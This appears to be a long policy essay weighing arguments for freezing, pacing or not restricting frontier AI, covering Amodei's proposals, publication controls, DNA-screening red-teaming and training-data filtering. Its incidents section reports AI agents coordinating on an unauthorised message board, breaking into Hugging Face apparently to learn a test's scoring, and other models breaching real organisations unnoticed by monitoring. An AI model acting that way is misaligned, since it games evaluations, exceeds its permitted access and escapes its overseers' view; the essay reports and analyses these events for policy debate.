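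One reason not to add restrictions is that a model often has too little information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone stealing passwords. Strict refusals would block the honest user, while an attacker could split the work into requests that look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack has to happen. This means mail filters, browser warnings and staff training for phishing, and screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials for biological weapons. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

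Opponents of new restrictions also consider nonproliferation brittle. Protection that relies on keeping a capability secret disappears at once if someone steals the model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train a model with the same capability. Resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, spreads the defence across many places.

Supporters of a freeze could answer that resilience assumes people survive the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. They think organisations would test a system in less important work before trusting it with more, and that the defences against human attackers would also work against a misaligned system. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable than people has little reason to trust either safeguard. The two sides disagree mostly about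 what AI will become, and trials of present models can't resolve that.

Resilience is also hard to achieve, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has been poor at providing them. Restricting a few companies is easier. If governments neither restrict AI nor strengthen their defences, research will continue without the protection this argument relies on.

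In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she argues against the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

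Her objection rests on the falling cost of matching a given level of ability, which also led the MIRI group to propose restricting research. The cost of training the most advanced model rises each year, so a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters. But a policy against terrorists has to block a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner make smallpox, that more people can afford every year. Toner imagines nuclear weapons that needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

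Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Governments could use it to invest in vaccines, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security. OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The Hong trial did not confirm that beginners got that much help, but starting early wastes little if the forecast is wrong, because better vaccines and disease monitoring are useful anyway.

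Toner supports some controls. She favours short, targeted delays that lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private at first. She thinks chip export controls could limit how many organisations can train frontier models, even though they can't stop someone running a small model in a basement. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She says the buffer might be too short if progress were very fast. Her essay is a strong argument against denying access indefinitely, but it gives little support to having no new restrictions.

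### Who would hold the power

Zuckerberg objects to restrictions because he wants the benefits and power of AI spread among many people rather than held by a handful of companies, institutions or governments. On 10 August 2026 he published an essay, "The Future is for Everyone", together with Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer. According to Reuters, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that extreme concentration is the only safe path, and asked for lower US barriers to open models.

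Meta would gain from the lower barriers Zuckerberg asks for, though that does not make him wrong. His essay appeared at an awkward time, days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

Leicht describes in more detail how power could become concentrated in government. He says US officials told OpenAI to hold back a series of models and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Under a recent executive order, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, helps decide which models fall under national security authority. Leicht expects each new danger to justify another small restriction until companies need permission to host, release or export a model. Much of the process might be secret, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were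 using it well.

He still thinks the security risks are real and that governments will not tolerate unrestricted access for long. He wants to divide the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, which is an argument about how to design controls, not against having them. Open models would not remove concentration either. Kapoor and colleagues say open models may increase competition among companies that build on AI, but probably not among the few that supply chips and computing power.

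Zuckerberg prefers to let each company set its own pace. In September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied that every laboratory already has good reasons to make its models safe. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his reasoning that users will avoid agents that don't follow their instructions and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and did not ask its competitors to do the same. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators, and says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products for people rather than to a race towards recursive self-improvement. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument, calling safety an engineering matter and saying that market pressure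 would hold companies accountable (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

These incentives mainly protect customers. Criminals want a model that follows instructions perfectly, and their victims may never have used it. After a very large attack, liability might not compensate those victims, because a court may be unable to trace the damage to a particular model or the company may be unable to pay.

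### Slowing down while rivals continue

Trump's argument is about competition with China. Asked on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. He also said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, but did not explain how. A lead would give the United States more influence over how others use AI, but it would not stop American models from misbehaving or American criminals from misusing them.

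The stronger version of the argument assumes only that restraint by one side doesn't work, which supporters of a freeze also believe. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that limits adopted by single companies or countries will be very hard to maintain until the United States, China and the main laboratories negotiate together. China's foreign ministry showed little interest in taking part and dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Strand's point is an argument against slowing down alone, but not against an agreement.

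ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether slowing down alone would cost the United States its lead. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models' outputs, from published ideas, and from methods that American companies have shown to work. If those companies slowed down, China would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. Delaying releases might even widen the gap, because American companies could keep improving their models in private.

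These estimates depend on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is hard to observe from outside. ChinaTalk also expects direct limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it. People who share Trump's view that the winner takes everything may refuse to risk even that much, while those who think the lead matters less than what the models can do may accept that loss in exchange for more time.

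## The case for continuing under stronger controls

A company or government that wants more time for safety work can slow AI development, or attach conditions to it, without stopping it. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. A freeze on frontier development is infeasible and would give up large benefits.
2. Present safeguards do not keep up with what present models can do.
3. Some controls would reduce the risk at less cost than a freeze.

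If all of these are true, development should continue under those controls. Most supporters of a freeze agree that safeguards have fallen behind, so advocates of controls have to persuade them that controls are enough. Most opponents of new restrictions agree that a freeze would be a mistake, but advocates still have to persuade them that controls are necessary.

### Amodei's essays and the employees' letter

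Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the research that produces its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked another company. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with almost as much access as an employee). The law would also limit how fast AI could take over AI research.

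Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from Anthropic itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats the company's figure that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. The blog Noahpinion cites an Anthropic experiment in which models sped up AI training more than people did in the same amount of time. The blog finds the evidence less clear for research taste, the judgement of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. It also says the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 figure is closer to four months.

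Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It received 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

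The letter responds to the competitive pressure that keeps any one company from stopping alone. Its request was modest enough that people with different plans could sign it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI signatory opposed stopping AI, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

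OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers fear an acceleration, but it doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the vagueness. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising its benefits for commuters. He also doubted that "security measures" could contain an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because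 a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatures. This seems a reasonable trade for a request to prepare, but the signatories didn't endorse any particular control.

### Preparing governments to act

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar argument, addressed to governments. They start from five assumptions. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules. Nobody knows exactly when it will come or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some regulation because it is a dual-use technology that affects national security. Governments need a long time to build institutions that can regulate it well.

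The pair reject leaving safety to the market, because competition pushes companies to move quickly and markets deal badly with harm to people outside the transaction. They also reject strict precaution, meaning decisive restrictions before the evidence is in. They fear it would delay benefits and drive development to countries with less oversight, and they think it gives little guidance on what to regulate. The last objection holds for precaution as a general principle, but not for MIRI's draft treaty, which sets exact limits on computing power.

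Instead, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate. Governments would protect employees who reveal dangers, build the capacity to test models before release, write legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute, and require companies to report information about frontier models. Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place a negligible burden on companies and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Optimists and pessimists could both support the plan because it doesn't settle how strict the eventual rules should be. But a government could make all these preparations and still hesitate to use them.

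### Amodei's reasons against a freeze

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

He mainly has medical benefits in mind. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a decade-long freeze would lead to a great many preventable deaths. However, both freezes examined earlier would let people keep using existing models, and MIRI's draft could exempt medical technology. A freeze would therefore give up only the additional benefits of more capable general models, though these may still be large.

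Amodei believes AI can be safe because he thinks the risk depends on developers' choices. In the November essay, he rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can keep the risks very small, and that safe systems will be among the best defences against dangerous ones.

These reasons are compatible with slowing down, but Amodei says a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently on their own or do much deception or hacking. Current models can, and researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would now greatly reduce the risk.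 According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve alignment, testing, companies' day-to-day operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

This is plausible as a claim about alignment research. But the 2023 letter also asked for audits and for governments to track large stocks of computing power, neither of which required better models to study. Amodei's reasoning could also lead people to keep postponing a pause, since the next model will usually be more informative than the current one. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting until AI reaches human level because he expects a pause to be harder to achieve then.

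### A pause that binds everyone

The danger from authoritarian states is a strong reason for the United States not to stop alone. Zvi points out that Amodei appears to mean a pause by the United States, or by Anthropic, that China does not join. This objection may not apply to a pause that binds everyone, which supporters of a freeze want. Zvi also thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that the United States could therefore manage the danger even if it slowed down first.

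Amodei could answer that a pause binding everyone is infeasible. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, give reasons to think countries could at least verify such a pause. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it was doing so.

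Even if these estimates are right and verification is cheap, it doesn't help unless governments want an agreement. Trump and the Chinese government have both dismissed calls to slow down. But their resistance is also an obstacle to Amodei's own plan, which depends on international coordination. The feasibility argument favours pacing only if pacing is much easier to agree on than a freeze.

In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, but it would most directly slow the acceleration he fears.

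The US government can already act quickly, as it did when it held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases suggest that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle to controlling American companies than a lack of legal power. Stopping secret training abroad is much harder than stopping a release.

Zvi's other main reply is that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that AI can be built safely. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Anthropic should be able to build a much more capable system safely, or why Amodei would realise in time if it could not. This is a serious gap, because Amodei lists things that affect the risk, such as how well researchers can see inside a model, but doesn't show that any achievable level of care would be enough. He promises to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is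 impossible, but doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

Zvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a pause that included everyone. If so, Amodei's case would rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe, rather than on fear of China.

### The attacks by AI agents in 2026

The claim that safeguards have fallen behind rests largely on incidents in which models attacked real computers that were not part of their tests. In the largest, from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they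 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had been able to use a shared message board for months during training, and that OpenAI detected this only after the attack. For an argument about safeguards, this monitoring failure is more worrying than the break-in, because a company can't correct behaviour it doesn't detect.

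*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how the mood changed after the attack became public. Researchers had sounded optimistic about alignment just before. Altman later called the attack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training on the models involved.

Other companies had smaller incidents. Anadolu Agency reported on 30 July that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. A Meta model hacked another company shortly before Zuckerberg published his August essay. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest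 models.

The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves open whether the summer's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or industry-wide negligence. Anthropic's badly configured tests suggest negligence, but the coordination among OpenAI's agents is harder to explain that way. Safeguards failed in either case, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Companies could correct negligence with better procedures, without slowing down. If the models tend to behave like this, researchers may need time to find out why and how to prevent it.

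*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes the view of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is one well-informed person's judgement, but it goes against his employer's commercial interest in moving quickly.

The incidents provide less evidence about safeguards against misuse, because no user asked the models to attack anyone. Anthropic seems to think those safeguards also need work. According to Freedom Bunker, the company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

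### The damage so far was small

Opponents of new restrictions can reply that these attacks did little harm. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a more capable group of agents that is just as badly aligned. In September he predicted that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

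He doesn't say how he arrived at this figure or the timing. He also assumes that capability will keep growing while alignment doesn't improve, although the attack prompted companies to work harder on alignment.

Still, the small losses don't show that the safeguards worked. OpenAI failed to isolate its agents or detect what they were doing, and the damage may have stayed small partly because the attack targeted information about a test. Agents with a different goal might have done much more harm with the same access. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in The Times of Israel's article that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, where they don't tolerate crashes.

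The size of the damage matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention. What has already happened seems enough to justify inexpensive measures, such as better isolation of agents during tests and closer inspection by outsiders. The case for slowing the whole industry depends more on Amodei's prediction, or at least a milder version of it.

### Whether controls would cost less than a freeze

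Amodei thinks slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress gives up relatively little, but the loss looks larger judging by some of his own figures. He called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yet he hopes pacing could provide an extra year or two. If China kept its present pace, a slowdown that long could erase the entire American lead.

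His answer is to restrict exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another to copy that model's abilities. ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese companies would slow down if they had less to copy would also support his case. But unless these measures slow China considerably or China agrees to slow down, long pacing has much the same weakness that Amodei sees in a freeze.

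Controls are easier to adjust than a freeze. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies and governments should not wait for the science of AI risk to mature, which might take decades. He pointed to if-then commitments, in which companies promise to adopt certain protections if a model shows certain abilities. The early versions were vague and poorly justified, but he thought companies could try them, notice problems and improve them, as they do with products. This is a good reason to begin with imperfect controls, but the approach works only if companies notice problems before one causes a disaster, and they may not. OpenAI, for example, overlooked its agents' message board for months.

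Some critics doubt that Amodei's controls would reduce the risk much. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks AI progress could accelerate dramatically even under Amodei's proposals.

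If these critics are right, controls are less burdensome than a freeze mainly because they achieve less. Their objection is most convincing against rules that let a company proceed once its model has passed a test. It applies less to measures such as protecting model weights from theft, which can help even if no one can predict exactly what a model will do.

Amodei also expects careful practices to spread through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that companies follow one another. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei called for the industry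 to slow down.

The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile.

### Advocates who sell the systems

The leading advocates of these controls sell the systems they want to control. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's September essay, and all run companies competing to build frontier models. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a public share offering. OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while it continues its safety work.

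In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning this competition and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that established companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. New companies might then be unable to compete, whether or not the rules made AI safer.

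O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, defends the advocates' motives. He writes that he signed the employees' letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because they find it disturbing that people in the industry are really this worried.

Sincere people can misjudge a risk when their income depends on the answer. This conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's belief that Anthropic can build much more capable AI safely. It matters less for the failures at OpenAI, because METR investigated them independently.

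Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay but says people should judge Anthropic by its actions. He wrote on social media that the company had supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the sensible measures Amodei describes. He suggests that someone draft the strong bill described in the essay and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

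## Controls on what researchers publish and release

Research is easiest to control before researchers share it, so many proposals focus on what they publish and release. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that people may oppose such controls for different reasons. They may think the research is harmless, expect another group to publish the same thing anyway, or believe that much more dangerous systems are too far off to need rules now.

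### From impact statements to secrecy

The mildest control is an impact statement, in which researchers explain how others might misuse their work. They decide what it contains, usually when the research is finished. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of safer training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had worked only with harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology and would keep one dataset private as a precaution. Other researchers could describe a serious risk and still publish everything. Impact statements also depend on people who may rarely think about misuse.

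Review before publication lets someone other than the authors help decide what to release. In 2019 Google said that before sharing its research it considered the potential for abuse, the balance of benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and whether anything could reduce the danger. Journal editors can also review for misuse, as they did when they cut details from Urbina and Ekins's paper on toxic molecules. But editors often see a paper only after its authors have posted a draft online. A company that reviews its own work may call a result too dangerous to share when it mainly wants to keep it from competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya think established institutions could make such decisions more legitimate. Biology already has specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has organisations that manage the disclosure of software flaws.

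A developer can also delay a release or stage it, starting with a weaker version and watching what people do with it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", released larger versions over the following months, and published the complete model in November. Many prominent researchers criticised the decision, including Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the episode matters mostly as an early trial of staged release. A delay does little good unless someone uses the time to build a defence, and it fails if another group releases an equivalent model in the meantime.

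Authors can instead publish a finding on time but withhold the details needed to reproduce it. They usually settle this with the editors shortly before publication. Honest scientists then can't check the result, while a skilled attacker may still be able to work out the missing details.

Managed access gives the withheld material to people whose identity and purpose a gatekeeper has checked. The gatekeeper decides on each applicant, often long after the paper has appeared. The gatekeeper may approve the wrong person, or an honest user may lose the files. Approval may also be too slow. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says scientists may wait up to 30 days for approval to work with restricted sequences on its biology platform.

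The strictest option is to withhold the work entirely. Researchers may choose this themselves, or a government may press them to. In 2023 a White House official recommended something close to this to scientists who had found a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Secrecy keeps knowledge of a danger from defenders as well as attackers, and it lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery.

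### AI-redesigned toxins and DNA screening

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Before making the DNA, the company uses software to check the order for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous microbes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) describes how Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder in autumn 2023 whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that this software would no longer recognise it.

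Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, tested the idea while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, the team used open-source software to redesign 72 legally controlled proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. They produced more than 70,000 DNA sequences, which existed only on computers, and checked whether screening tools would flag them.

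In early tests, virtually all the redesigned ricin sequences passed screening when the researchers sent them to four synthesis companies, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that every variant of certain proteins got past at least one screening tool. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the team's paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, says that not all the tools could detect the redesigned sequences reliably, which implies that some could. The "up to 100%" in eWeek's headline therefore describes the worst results, not the average.

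After the makers of the screening software repaired it, the tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that were more likely, according to computer predictions, to work like the original protein. This is a large improvement, but some tools could still perform well below the average, and a dangerous order needs to pass only one company's screening.

It is also unclear how serious the flaw was, because nobody had made the proteins to see whether they worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* and tested the approach on harmless proteins in a laboratory. Their results suggest that the design tools they used may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software. The flaw was still worth repairing, because a repair was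 available and design tools are improving.

### Ten months of confidential repair

Horvitz and Wittmann brought their paper to the workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. They kept the work confidential only while they looked for a repair. They treated the flaw as a "zero-day", the computer security term for a weakness that a product's makers don't yet know about. Researchers who find one usually tell the people who can repair it, and publish only after those people have done so.

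AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (an industry group) and biosecurity experts in federal agencies. The team then worked confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, software makers and biosecurity organisations to find and fix weaknesses. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

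Early in the project, Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom the team should tell. The team decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This is a sensible way to choose collaborators, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because some of the people who could repeat an experiment quickly may have bad intentions.

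The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about publication. Horvitz (2025) recalls in *When AI Meets Biology* that they disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted to withhold anything that might help an attacker.

The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS sorts this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the critical software. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything. IBBIS may declassify material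 once the danger has passed, and may transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this permanently.

*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information. He explains the procedure but doesn't report how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused, so it is hard to judge whether the system lets the right people in. The committee also has an easier task than it would with a popular AI model, because relatively few scientists need this data.

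The circumstances were unusually favourable to confidential disclosure. The software's makers could repair the flaw, and the few people who needed to act were easy to find and wanted to help. Many dual-use discoveries have no such remedy. When Urbina and Ekins showed that a drug-discovery program could propose nerve agents, there was no single piece of software to update. Longer confidentiality would have helped less in their case, unless chemical suppliers had used the time to improve their checks.

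Even in the DNA case, the repair may not last. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested the repaired tools against a harder attempt at evasion. Two of the four performed well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But all of these tools work by detecting similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they will miss working toxins that look very different from natural ones if AI becomes able to design them. The team found that current design programs seem largely unable to produce such proteins, which leaves some time to develop a replacement for the tools. The replacement would have to predict what a protein does, and no such system is ready for use. The team again left its sensitive data with IBBIS.

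### Grading biological tools and data by hazard

The IBBIS arrangement covers one research team's data and code. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) want to apply managed access to AI tools throughout biology. They work for NTI, a nonprofit that tries to reduce nuclear and biological threats. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises their framework as setting stricter access rules for riskier tools. For example, a program that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins might stay open to everyone, while users might have to apply for access to one that helps design viruses.

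Others would set levels of access to the data that such tools learn from, which moves the decision earlier, to when a laboratory or agency first deposits its results. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, proposes tiered access to the biological data that US federal agencies hold, which are now scattered across many repositories with inconsistent rules. EBRC argues that coordinating access has become necessary because AI models can now combine data from all of these repositories, and it presents tiers as a way to make open data safe. "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy article in *Science*, addresses the same problem.

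Grading data is harder if models can combine data from many places, because two datasets that are harmless separately may together teach a model something dangerous. Graders would have to consider everything else a developer could obtain. They would also have to revise grades as models improved. Grading would do little about hazardous data that people have already downloaded, so it is most useful for new experiments. A country that graded its data strictly would gain less if data from similar experiments elsewhere remained open.

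### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Leaving hazardous data out of a model's training can make the model less dangerous without restricting who can use it. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from all domains of life, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. These viruses were fairly easy to identify because genome databases usually record what kind of organism a virus infects. Hazardous text is harder to filter out because dangerous facts may appear in an otherwise ordinary biology paper.

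O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried it with text. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One model learned from the full collection of documents, and the others from versions with hazardous biology removed. The models had the same architecture and trained on the same amount of text, so they could be compared directly.

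The filter worked in two steps. First, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on dual-use biology. A small AI classifier then checked whether each flagged document contained hazardous knowledge. The strictest version of the filter used only the first step and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A milder version added the classifier in the final phase to restore documents that used the listed terms but contained no hazardous knowledge, and it removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

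The group tested the models' remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons knowledge but harmless in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four answers would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them. On this harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

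The researchers saw no loss of ability on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. But the strict filter removed about one document in twelve, many of them presumably harmless biology, and the group acknowledges that this could affect a model in ways standard tests miss. A biologist would want to know how well a filtered model handles ordinary virology, where useful and hazardous knowledge overlap most. The group left virology out of its general tests because of this overlap.

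### How well filtering survives fine-tuning

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to withstand changes to the weights. Earlier methods mostly trained a finished model to refuse or suppress dangerous answers, and attackers could undo that training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models still resisted the fine-tuning, outperforming the earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

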